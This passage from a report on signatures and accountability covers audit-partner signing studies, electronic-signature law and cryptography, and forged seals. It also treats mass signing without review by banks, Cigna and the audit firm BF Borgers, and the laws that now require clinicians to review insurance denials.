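Chan Li then worked on an American study that found much less. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) examined between 2,203 and 3,226 companies, depending on the measure, in the years before and after Form AP. Abnormal accruals were lower afterward, but they might have fallen anyway, so the researchers added two comparison groups. One was large companies that had already named their partners in material from shareholder meetings, and the other was companies whose auditors had signed shortly before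 the rule began.

Eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no statistically significant change relative to these groups. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already named partners, but not relative to the other group. For abnormal accruals, the 95% confidence interval in the first comparison ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014, so even the largest fall in that range was less than half the British estimate.

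American studies disagree partly because not all of them used a comparison group. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reported better audits and higher fees in the first year of Form AP, but they had no comparison group. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?* (2021) followed companies for up to three years and reported some improvements, but could not rule out zero effect when it used British companies as a control.

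Carcello and Li also used comparison groups, so these can't explain why the British and American results differ. Cunningham and colleagues suggest two other reasons. American partners already faced more lawsuits and closer regulation, so naming them may have added little accountability. And a name on a separate form may not have the psychological effect of a signature.

Both explanations are plausible, but evidence from the Netherlands counts against them. Partners there were required to sign the audit report itself, in a country with no tradition of doing so. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) found no substantial change in audit quality, and its tests suggested that they would have detected an economically significant one.

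Canada introduced three ways of identifying audit partners at different times: a permit number in the report for Quebec auditors, Form AP for companies also listed in the United States, and a name in the report for the rest. These differences let Bédard and colleagues compare Canadian companies with one another. They ran four tests on each of eight measures of audit quality, including later corrections to the accounts, and only three of the 32 results were significant. All three suggested better audits, but chance would produce one or two significant results at the usual 5% threshold and about three at a looser 10%.

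This makes the British finding look like the exception. Bédard and colleagues note that the signature rule arrived with other changes in the Companies Act and around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. Comparing British companies with foreign ones removes the effects of the crisis only if the crisis affected both groups in the same way. Britain may have benefited from the rule, but it would be unwise to expect the same improvement elsewhere.

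### Signing at the top of the form

A more famous claim about signatures came in 2012, when Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. They proposed that signing first brought ethics to mind while it could still affect the answers.

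In one of the paper's laboratory experiments, 101 participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and were paid accordingly. The paper reported that 37% of those who signed at the top exaggerated, against 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In a field experiment with an insurer, covering 13,488 policies, customers reported their cars' mileage, which they had a reason to understate because higher mileage could mean higher premiums. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles per car, a difference of roughly 10%. Government agencies began trying signatures at the top of their own forms.

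In 2020 the same five researchers and two colleagues, Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, reported that they could not reproduce the effect. They ran five variations with 4,559 participants in total, then repeated the original laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, more than ten times as many as before. Signing first made no difference to honesty. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers already had very different mileages before anyone signed the new form, which should not have happened if customers were assigned at random.

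The following year, the behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had almost certainly fabricated the insurance data. Real mileages cluster around typical distances, but in this data every distance up to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and nobody had driven further. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021. In 2023 the bloggers reported signs of tampering in the laboratory data too. Ariely and Gino, who had supplied the data, have both denied fabricating any.

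The failed replications show that moving the signature line doesn't make people more honest. They are weaker evidence about whether signing itself affects honesty, because the main comparison was between people who all signed.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality* (2019), participants played auditors in a simulated market. They misreported less when the rules disclosed their identity, and even less when they also had to sign. The effect came mainly from people who had scored higher on sensitivity to social norms in an earlier questionnaire. So signing may make some people more careful, at least in a short game with few other pressures. In real audits, colleagues already review a partner's work and a regulator may inspect it, and researchers have struggled to find any extra effect from the signature.

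Naming a partner can still be useful, apart from how it feels to sign. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that when a company had to correct its accounts, shares in its audit partner's other clients did worse than those of other companies affected by the news, by an average of 0.86 percentage points. Investors seem to have used the names to work out which other accounts to doubt. To do that, they need a public record linking each partner to their audits, which Form AP provides without anyone signing their own name on the report.

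## Electronic signatures and what they prove, 1999 to 2026

In the late 1990s engineers, executives and notaries still signed mostly in ink, and a business that closed a deal by email could not be sure a court would treat it as signed. Many state laws were written for paper documents, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston counted more than 2,500 such laws on the storage of cancelled cheques alone.

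The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws issued the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in 1999 as a model for states to adopt. It counts any "electronic sound, symbol, or process" as a signature if a person adopts it with the intent to sign. With that intent, a click on "I agree", a name typed in an email or a voice on an answering machine can qualify; without it, none of them is a signature. Where another law requires a signature, an electronic one is enough. Every state except New York has adopted UETA, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and New York has its own law on electronic signatures.

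Congress passed the other law, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), in June 2000. It covers business that crosses state or national borders. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2023), nobody may deny legal effect to a signature in such business "solely because it is in electronic form". Both laws exclude wills, and E-SIGN also excludes court documents and family law.

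### Licensed signers and electronic agents

Neither E-SIGN nor UETA lets an unlicensed person seal plans, because each law only bars rejecting a signature solely for being electronic. If a drafter with no licence types their own name on a set of drawings and files them, the permit office can reject the drawings because the signer is not an engineer, just as it could on paper. E-SIGN changes rules that a record must be written, signed or on paper, and it expressly leaves other legal requirements alone. UETA does much the same. For example, it let notaries sign electronically, but the notary still had to be in the room with the person signing until states began to allow video.

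E-SIGN also lets agencies set standards and formats for the records people file with them, so a regulator can ask for more than a click. With narrow exceptions, a regulator can't use this power to require paper filings again.

Both laws cover electronic agents, programs that act without a person reviewing each action. One of UETA's examples is a car maker's computer that orders parts when stock runs low. If the supplier's computer accepts the order, the two companies have a contract, even if no human at either company knew about it. According to the official comments, the intention that contract law normally requires "flows from the programing and use of the machine". The signature belongs to whoever uses the program, never to the program. Under E-SIGN, which is a little more cautious, a contract is not invalid because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action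 is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

A customer who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, such as ordering 1,000 items instead of 100, can sometimes cancel the transaction if the program gave them no chance to correct it. The program's owner has no matching right when the program makes an error, and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The drafters anticipated that artificial intelligence might let such programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

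If an engineer set a program to put their name on every finished drawing, UETA would probably attribute those signatures to the engineer. But attribution establishes only whose signatures they are. The engineer would still owe whatever supervision or review the state's licensing law requires, and signing automatically would give the licensing board good evidence of a breach.

### How a digital signature works

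If the supposed signer of an electronic document denies signing it, someone has to prove that they did. UETA accepts any kind of evidence for this and gives no technology special legal weight. A typed name is weak evidence because anyone can type it, while a digital signature is much stronger.

The signing software first runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a hash of 256 bits. Changing one digit on a drawing gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The Florida Administrative Code lets engineers use the hash without the remaining steps. The engineer puts the hash on a "signature report", then signs and seals that report by hand, and the plans count as sealed as long as their hash matches the one on the report.

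Next, the software combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should control. RSA, a widely used method, starts from two prime numbers. If they are 3 and 11, their product is 33, a suitable public key is 3 and the matching private key is 7. (The keys match because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, the number you get by subtracting 1 from each prime and multiplying the results.) If the hash is 4, the software computes 4⁷, which is 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone with the public key can check it by computing 16³, which is 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, the same as the hash. If somebody has altered the plans since they were signed and their hash is now 5, the check fails. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key, so real keys use a product more than 600 digits long.

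A public key is a number that does not identify its owner. So a company called a certification authority checks the signer's identity and issues a certificate, a file linking the signer's name to the public key. The authority signs the certificate with its own private key.

In the last step, software on the reader's computer verifies the signature. It recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature. It also checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate and has not revoked it.

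A successful check is strong evidence that somebody used that key on exactly that file. It does not show who was at the keyboard. An assistant who knew the password could have signed. It also doesn't show that the key's owner opened the file, because signing 200 sheets takes no longer than signing one. The comments to UETA add that a person can use a private key just to access a system, without intending to sign anything. A digital signature is much better than ink for identifying the signer and detecting changes, but like ink, it provides no evidence that the signer did the work beyond their own statement.

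### Tying the signature to a person

Regulators can add rules about who holds the key and what the signer must do before using it. The rules for Florida engineers, American prescribers and signers in the European Union differ a good deal in how closely they tie the signature to a human being.

The Florida Administrative Code's *Procedures for Digitally Signing and Sealing Electronically Transmitted Plans* (2025) requires an engineer to have a certification authority authenticate their identity. The signature must be unique to the engineer, verifiable, under their sole control, and invalidated by any change to the file. If several engineers sign one file, each must describe the parts they take responsibility for.

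Paper plans require more signing than digital ones. The Florida Administrative Code's *Procedures for Physically Signing and Sealing Plans* (2015) requires an engineer to sign by hand every page that needs a seal and prohibits scanned or copied signatures, while a single digital signature covers the whole file. Signing every page never proved that the engineer had read them all, but the engineer at least had to have each page in front of them to sign it.

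The rules for controlled drug prescriptions are much more detailed. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) first allowed practitioners to issue them electronically in 2010, and the eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010) sets out the conditions. Prescribers start with identity proofing, in which an approved company checks who they are, then sends their signing credential by two separate routes, such as email and post. A hospital can do the proofing for its own staff by checking their photo identification, state licence and DEA registration.

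To sign, the prescriber needs two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a device that generates codes; and a biometric, such as a fingerprint. They may not let anyone else use these. A prescriber whose device goes missing must report it within one business day of discovering the loss, or may be responsible for prescriptions someone else signs with it.

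Staff can do a large part of the work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for creating a controlled substance prescription* lets an agent of the prescriber enter the data, but only the prescriber may sign. The prescriber is also responsible if what the agent entered breaks the rules. The signing itself then goes as follows:

1. The software lists the prescriptions for one patient and shows each drug, strength, quantity and set of directions, along with the patient's name.
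2. The prescriber marks each prescription as ready to sign. If anyone changes these details afterwards, the prescriber has to review the prescription and mark it again.
3. With the details still on the screen, the software displays a statement that completing the two-factor step is a legal signature.
4. The prescriber completes that step, and the software digitally signs the prescription and stores a copy.

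A doctor can sign several controlled substance prescriptions with one two-factor authentication only if they are all for the same patient, so the doctor can't sign for a whole day's patients at once. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription* bars the software from sending a prescription that nobody has signed this way.

The key in the last step normally belongs to the software, though the eCFR's *Digitally signing the prescription with the individual practitioner's private key* lets prescribers use their own. When the software's key is used, the cryptography shows only that the application signed, and the link to a human depends on the application's sign-in controls. This is presumably why the DEA also requires an outside auditor or certifier to examine the software, and two people to take part in any change to who may sign. Together,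 these controls make it likely that the right person had the right prescription on the screen, but they don't show whether that person read it or whether the patient needed the drug.

Under the European Union's eIDAS regulation, which has applied to signatures since 2016, only a human being can create an electronic signature. Companies and public bodies use electronic seals instead, which are unrelated to the seals of licensed professionals. American law mostly lacks this distinction. Signatures and seals can use identical cryptography, but their legal effects differ. A qualified electronic signature, the highest grade, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It requires an identity check by a supervised provider and a certified device to protect the key. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the data is intact and came from the named organisation, but it does not represent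 any individual's approval.

The more secure grades of signature also require a key that the signer can keep under their sole control, whereas a seal requires only a key under the organisation's control. A company can therefore have a server seal thousands of invoices with nobody present, and this lets automated systems show where a document came from without implying that somebody approved it. UETA and E-SIGN, by contrast, define "person" to include corporations, so a company's automatic mark and an individual's considered approval can both be electronic signatures.

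Of the three, the DEA's rules come closest to making a human look at what they are signing. eIDAS is strict about who can create a signature but has no equivalent of the prescriber's review screen. It leaves national law to decide which documents need a signature and who must sign them. Florida's rule secures the engineer's key and relies on the separate duty of responsible charge for everything else.

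### The SEC keeps one signature in ink

The SEC took longer to stop requiring handwritten signatures. Companies had long filed their reports electronically with typed signatures. But the SEC also required each signer to sign a separate page by hand, at or before the time of filing, to adopt the typed signature as their own, according to BCLP's *Good News* (2020).

The SEC's *Electronic Signatures in Regulation S-T Rule 302* (2020) let people sign the signature page electronically from December 4, 2020. According to JD Supra, the signer must first sign by hand a document attesting to their use of an electronic signature. The SEC's filing manual then requires the signing process to check the signer's credentials and record the time of each signature.

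The company keeps the hand-signed document for as long as the person may sign electronically, and for at least seven years after their most recent electronic signature. It must give the SEC a copy on request, according to Olshan's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Permit the Use of Electronic Signatures* (2020). Each executive's electronic signatures therefore still depend on a handwritten one. The paperwork is there in case an executive later denies having signed, and the SEC doesn't need to look at it when a report arrives.

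### Forged seals

Florida's engineering board has accused Enrique Fernandez Jr. of forging his father's signature and using his father's seal on inspection reports and other documents for buildings in the Miami area. His father, an engineer, died in 2018. The 293-page complaint has 724 counts, according to Local 10 News' *Unlicensed engineer faces millions in fines after Local 10 investigation* (2025). Each count carries a fine of up to $5,000, so the total could reach $3.6 million. Fernandez denies the allegations and says the board has "the wrong Enrique Fernandez". He faced no criminal charge as of June 2025.

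Florida lets builders hire private inspectors instead of government ones, and the board alleges that Fernandez worked as a private inspector for several firms. Local 10 News' *Safety concerns arise after South Florida engineer suspected* (2024) reported that the inspections covered plumbing, electrical and mechanical work at sites including a nine-storey apartment building. One firm dismissed him when he failed to produce a valid licence, though it denies that any forgery occurred while he worked there. Other engineers re-inspected the work and found no safety hazards.

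The board also alleges that he renewed his father's licence after the death and redirected its emails to himself. If so, an official who looked up the number would have found a current licence in the right name. ENR's *Florida Board* reports that the case began when a contractor or agency noticed irregularities in the reports and complained about the father. The board discovered that the father was dead only after that complaint.

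A digital certificate might not have helped much, because the son's own identity documents presumably show almost the same name as the licence. To tell the two men apart, a certification authority would have had to compare something like a date of birth with the board's records, but Florida's rule requires it only to authenticate the engineer's identity.

Many forgers start from a genuine document. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers warns that people who once worked with an engineer keep old sealed files and copy the seal onto new plans. In an Alabama case that Huett describes, an unlicensed builder commissioned a sealed design for a metal building and then reused the engineering information on many other buildings. Engineers from four states testified that he had forged their seals, and he eventually went to jail.

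The board mainly advises engineers on keeping their genuine seals out of circulation. It tells them not to share unprotected copies of sealed files or show their seal in sample plans online, and to search freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork for people using their name or licence number. It also asks people to report engineers' deaths so that it can mark the licences "Deceased". Its chair, Gonzalez (2026), recommends password-protected digital signatures from certified authorities. He adds that engineers who had no part in the misuse of their seal are typically not liable for the work. That is fair to the engineer, but it leaves anyone hurt by the building without the licensed, insured person who appeared to be responsible for the work.

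Florida's fines have been modest for a single forgery. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers imposed a $5,000 fine for a dead engineer's seal on plans for one project (*Final Order Carlos Blanco*, 2026) and a $75,000 fine for 15 counts involving two dead engineers (*Final Order Cesar Jofre*, 2024). Since July 2026, fines for practising engineering without a licence have risen with each repeat offence, to $10,000 for a second violation and $25,000 for a fifth (Florida Engineering Society, *Bill Cracking Down on Unlicensed Engineering Activity in Florida Becomes Law*, 2026).

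### Who checks the seal

Florida requires every digitally sealed file to carry the words "Signature must be verified on any electronic copies", but doesn't specify who must verify it. In practice the permit office does, if anyone does, and everyday file handling makes verification harder. According to the Town of Palm Beach's *Digital Signatures*, converting a signed file to another format or saving it under a new name can remove the signature. A broken signature may therefore result from fraud or from a simple mistake, and staff who often see such mistakes may stop suspecting fraud.

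Even when a signature is valid, somebody also has to check that the licence is current and, ideally, that the engineer knows about the filing. In April 2025 Oklahoma's health department received an application to build a public bathing place. The application bore the seal of Wara Mendieta, an engineer who in 2023 had left the firm involved. The signature did not match the one on file with the state engineering board, the seal looked altered, and the email address given for him was at his former firm's domain. The case nevertheless began with Mendieta's own complaint two months later, according to the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Oklahoma State Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors 2026-14A* (2026). The board proposed fines of $20,000 each for the firm and Earnest Isch, who had no current engineering licence.

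The Oklahoma forgery would probably have been exposed within days if every filing under an engineer's licence number had triggered an automatic message to the engineer's address in the board's records. This would not have worked in the Florida case if the board's allegations are right, because the message would have gone to the son. It also would not expose an engineer who willingly lends out a genuine seal, since that engineer knows about the filing and has no reason to complain.

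## Signing without review, 2010 to 2026

When an engineer lends out a genuine seal, documents carry the right person's sign-off even though that person never examined them. Bank employees, insurance doctors and auditors have done the same on a much larger scale, signing documents without examining them. They received far more than they could have read.

### How many documents one person can review

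A signer who has six hours a day for review and spends ten minutes on each document can review 36. If 1,000 arrive, that is at most 3.6%. The signer could still sign all 1,000 in the same six hours, at about 22 seconds each, but this wouldn't raise the share reviewed.

More generally, suppose *N* documents arrive each day for *s* signers, who each have *h* hours and need *t* minutes per document. The largest share they can review is 60*hs* / (*tN*), capped at 100%.

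Faster preparation raises *N* without changing the other numbers. Suppose an office has one signer and 12 drafters, and each drafter needs two hours to prepare a document. In six hours they produce 36 documents, which is as many as the signer can review. If software cuts drafting time to 12 minutes, the same drafters produce 360, and the signer can review only 10% of them. To review every document again, the office must add nine signers or limit output to 36 a day, which would give up the entire gain from the software.

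The office could also try to shorten the review. Software can help, for instance by showing each figure's source next to it. But in this example, review would have to fall from ten minutes to one for the office to keep up. A minute might be enough to compare a loan balance with a bank record, but not to work out the load on a brick pier.

Another option is to review a random sample of 36 of the day's 1,000 documents, or 3.6%. If 2% of the documents contain a serious error, the sample has about a 52% chance of including at least one of them. Over five such days the chance rises to about 97%, so sampling is a good way to discover that something is wrong with the process. However, about 19 of each day's 20 faulty documents still go out. And if each signature is supposed to mean that the signer checked that document, 964 of the day's signatures are false.

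### Foreclosure affidavits

In 23 American states and other jurisdictions, a lender that wanted to foreclose on a home had to go to court. One of its employees usually swore in an affidavit that the lender held the mortgage and that the borrower was behind on payments, and a notary certified the signature. Judges routinely decided these cases from written filings, without a trial, so they depended on the affidavit being accurate.

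By 2010, employees at the largest mortgage companies were signing affidavits in bulk, a practice that became known as robo-signing. The inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which insures many home loans, investigated five of the companies. The team leader of Ally Financial's foreclosure department had testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month without checking them against the supporting documents, according to the inspector general's *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). Even if he had done nothing else in an eight-hour day, he would have had 72 seconds for each affidavit.

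Bank of America's incomplete logs show 809,000 documents signed in the two years to September 2010, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). One manager estimated that she signed 100 documents a day in half an hour or less, or at most 18 seconds each. Another testified that she spent two to three minutes on each document and signed for up to two hours a day. This is hard to believe, because the logs show 8,884 documents with her signature in July 2010, or about 420 per working day. At two minutes each, these would have taken 14 hours a day, and signing them in two hours would have left about 17 seconds for each.

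Signers often assumed that someone else had checked the figures. One manager said a vice president had told her the information was verified, so she only had to find the sticky note that marked where to sign. Staff in India verified the amounts owed, but the American employees who testified could not explain how. Quality control staff mostly checked that the name and title stamps were straight and legible.

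The notaries had a much narrower job, which was to watch the person sign, and they generally didn't do it either. One notary said the bank set a target of 75 to 80 documents an hour and evaluated him on whether he met it. Two employees testified that they had raised concerns about the notarizations and that managers told them to carry on.

Some companies also met signing requirements by giving employees the necessary job title. Wells Fargo made people with little banking experience "vice president of loan documentation", a title whose only duty was to sign affidavits, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012). A company can appoint as many vice presidents as it needs, but not engineers or doctors, because the state decides who gets a licence.

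The banks argued in their defence that the borrowers really were in default. Ally reported in October 2010 that it had found no inappropriate foreclosures so far. Bank of America also reported no problems, though it planned to resubmit 102,000 affidavits. HUD's investigators checked the amounts in seven Bank of America affidavits and found the principal correct in all seven, but they also found interest errors of between $16 and $470. Seven affidavits are too few to estimate an error rate, but the results are consistent with the banks' claim that most of the debts were real. Even so, the affidavits falsely stated that the signer had personal knowledge of the debts, which mattered most to any borrower whom the bank had put in default by mistake.

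The practice came to light because lawyers questioned Ally's team leader under oath in foreclosure cases in Florida in December 2009 and Maine in June 2010. In February 2012 the five companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. More than $20 billion of this was relief for borrowers, such as reductions in what they owed. The settlement also required signers to review reliable evidence of the default before swearing to it, and required their employers to train them. The penalties fell on the companies, but the inspector general referred the notaries' violations to state officials in Texas and Pennsylvania.

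### Insurance denials at Cigna

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, were rejecting claims without opening the patient's file. Cigna had a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and a doctor denied them in batches with an electronic signature. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took 10 seconds to deny 50 claims.

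Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 in the first two months of that year. That many claims would take about 40 hours at the average speed and about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work, at ten minutes per claim.

The system also changed which claims Cigna denied. Normally a nurse screened a claim and then a doctor reviewed it. Processing a denial this way could cost the company a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for a cheap test. The doctor's signature had therefore protected patients by making denials expensive, which had little to do with medical judgment. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test without review. Cigna added the test after estimating that it would deny about 17,800 more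 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, which is less than a conventional denial could cost.

Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, argued that it only picked out claims the company had a right to deny. That may be true of most of the claims, but it was not true of Nick van Terheyden's. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary, and rejected his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor overruled the company seven months after the test. One Cigna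 document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

Cigna had not been penalised in court by August 2026. Patients sued in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process complied because doctors did use the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At this early stage the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true, so he has not ruled on what Cigna's doctors did.

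The patients have had trouble showing whose claims went through PXDX. Cigna produced a sworn statement that PXDX denials come with a separate letter, and that three of the patients had not received one. The three had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge found that they could not sue over the algorithm. Another patient, Randall Rentsch, received a letter mentioning PXDX, but says he learned how Cigna used it only from ProPublica's article, five years after the denial.

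By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides proposed that the patients file their request for a class action in late October, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The trial was then scheduled for November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

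### BF Borgers

Auditors have to document their work, which should make it harder to sign without doing any. BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm, faked this documentation. On its owner's instructions, staff copied the workpapers from a client's previous audit and changed the dates, according to the SEC (2024). The papers described planning meetings that never took place and falsely recorded that the owner, Benjamin Borgers, and a second reviewer had approved the work. In some cases one staff member entered several people's approvals within seconds, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers With Fraud* (2024).

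The firm's work went into more than 1,500 SEC filings by 369 clients between January 2021 and June 2023. At least 75% of those filings relied on audits or reviews that broke the auditing standards.

No figure exists for how long the partners spent on each audit, but their caseloads limit how long it could have been. Borgers was responsible for 141 filings in one year, according to Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* (2024), an opinion piece by a former official of the audit regulator, the PCAOB. In a 2,000-hour working year with no other duties, that leaves about 14 hours per filing. Auditors at another firm, Marcum, also had too many clients. One partner there oversaw 75 public companies, and one second reviewer was responsible for 118.

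PCAOB inspectors found problems at Borgers as early as 2019, when eight of the nine audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the opinion. The firm then had 80 public-company clients and three partners in charge of audits. By the next inspection it had 168 clients and four such partners, and all ten audits examined were deficient, according to the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022). In one, staff had completed many of the audit procedures after issuing the report. Across the two inspections, 18 of 19 audits were deficient, which is a very bad result even for a sample weighted towards risky audits.

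The firm nevertheless kept signing for years. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB, ended the firm's right to audit Canadian public companies in April 2024, after a 2023 inspection. In a settlement with the SEC that May, the firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and both accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC.

### A lent seal in the Virgin Islands

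Someone who lends a seal spends no time reviewing the documents. *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the U.S. Virgin Islands licensing board suspended two engineers, Francisco Nadal and Wayne Callwood, for six months. Nadal had let Callwood put Nadal's engineer's seal on land surveys for official recording. Nadal had no surveyor's licence, had not visited the properties, and had neither prepared nor supervised the surveys, so he did not have responsible charge of them.

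Callwood testified that a student had made the seal on a computer and that it was part of the template he used for all his surveys. No one therefore had to decide to add it to a survey. Nadal's name was misspelled on the seal, but the public office that recorded the surveys evidently did not object to the spelling. Callwood told the board that "everyone does it", but the board found that he had not supported this claim.

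The case began with a complaint in May 2023 from Lawrence Best, a surveyor with 58 years' experience, who paid for his own lawyer. The board found that Nadal had admitted to one of its members as early as 2019 that he was stamping surveys for Callwood. Best was mainly concerned about accuracy because he believed some property markers were far from where they should be. Best said the board would not rule on this without a court decision, although he suggested that a qualified surveyor could check the field notes. The order punishes the misuse of the seal but does not settle whether the boundaries are right. It also requires Nadal and Callwood to take an eight-hour ethics course and serve a year's probation.

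### Why nobody noticed sooner

| Case | Volume | Time per document | How it came to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure affidavits | Up to 10,000 a month from one Ally employee; at least 809,000 in two years at Bank of America | About a minute at Ally; 18 seconds or less for one Bank of America manager | Lawyers questioned a signer under oath | $25 billion settlement by five companies |
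| Cigna denials | More than 300,000 in two months | 1.2 seconds on average | Journalists saw internal records | None in court by August 2026; lawsuits continuing |
| BF Borgers audits | More than 1,500 filings in two and a half years | At most 14 hours per filing for the owner in one year | Regulators inspected and investigated | $14 million and permanent bans |
| Virgin Islands surveys | Every survey made from one template | None by the engineer whose seal it was | Another surveyor complained | Six-month suspensions |

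In the first three cases, the organisation rewarded volume. Bank of America rated staff on documents per hour. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PXDX cases they had cleared. BF Borgers charged low fees and took on more clients. There is no evidence of what Nadal gained by lending his seal.

Records of review were missing or useless. Bank of America logged how many documents each person signed but not how long they took. BF Borgers had plenty of records, but they were false. Cigna had damning figures on speed, which it used to manage productivity. Requiring signers to keep records would not have been enough in any of these cases unless someone outside the organisation also read them.

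The people who received the documents did not expose any of this. A judge with a foreclosure affidavit, or a patient with a denial letter, saw a signature from what looked like the right person and could not tell whether signing had taken a second or an hour. The only way to find out was to ask the signer or examine the work behind the signature, and the lawyers, reporters, inspectors and rival surveyor all did one or the other.

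Other people had known earlier. Bank of America's notaries had complained to their managers. Some Cigna executives had doubted that such fast denials were legal, but the company's lawyers approved them. The PCAOB had its inspection results, and a Virgin Islands board member had Nadal's admission. Penalties came more than four years after those warnings in the Borgers case and more than six years after in the Virgin Islands, so discovering the problem is evidently only part of the difficulty.

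### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Legislators have responded most directly to the insurance denials. California already had a rule that only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued in court that its doctors did make the denials, which shows the weakness of a rule that specifies who must decide but not what deciding involves.

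California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician who makes that decision has to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, which a doctor can't do without opening the file.

Texas passed SB 815 in 2025, which bars insurers from using algorithms or AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", according to Pierce in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The word "partly" makes the ban strict, though it is not entirely clear whether it applies when a doctor reads the file only because software flagged it. The Texas Medical Association backed the bill, and in 2026 the American Medical Association adopted a policy against using AI as a substitute for physician review of coverage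 decisions. Doctors have a professional interest in such rules, but also a good argument for them.

Two more state laws took effect in 2026. Nebraska's law, which took effect in January, bars insurers from using an algorithm as the sole basis for a denial on medical grounds. It is weaker than the Texas rule because an insurer can comply by adding almost any human contribution. Arizona's law, which took effect in July, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgment. Of the four laws, it is the most clearly aimed at preventing batch signing.

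None of the four sets a minimum time for a review or requires the insurer to prove, for each denial, that the clinician opened the file. A minimum time would be crude, since some claims are simple and a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else. But without such evidence, a regulator has to reconstruct what happened. Even a doctor who reads the file may defer to the software's recommendation, a tendency called automation bias, and no log would record that.

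Enforcement falls mainly to state regulators. The Texas Department of Insurance can audit how insurers use algorithms, and California's regulators can inspect the software. A wilful violation by a California health plan can be a crime. These powers could work well if regulators use them to request data like Cigna's scorecards, where an average review time of 1.2 seconds would be obvious.

Patients are in a weaker position. They often can't prove that an algorithm handled their claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. The judge in the Cigna case also agreed with the company that federal employee-benefits law blocks state-law claims for lost insurance benefits under employers' plans. That law also exempts plans that employers fund themselves from state insurance rules, and these plans cover most American workers who get insurance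 through their jobs.

Where the laws apply, they restrict only denials, so an insurer can still let software approve claims at any speed. To refuse a claim legally, it must pay for a clinician's time. It can hire more clinicians or go back to paying for tests that cost less than the review needed to refuse them.

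## Notarization by video, 2011 to 2026

A notary checks only who is signing and whether they intend to sign, which is much less than an insurer's doctor has to examine. Since 2011, nearly every American state has passed a law letting notaries do this over live video, and software now does most of the identification.

### In person

State laws differ on the details, but an ordinary notarial act has five steps. Here, "customer" means the person whose signature needs notarizing.

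1. The customer appears before the notary, close enough for the two to see and hear each other.
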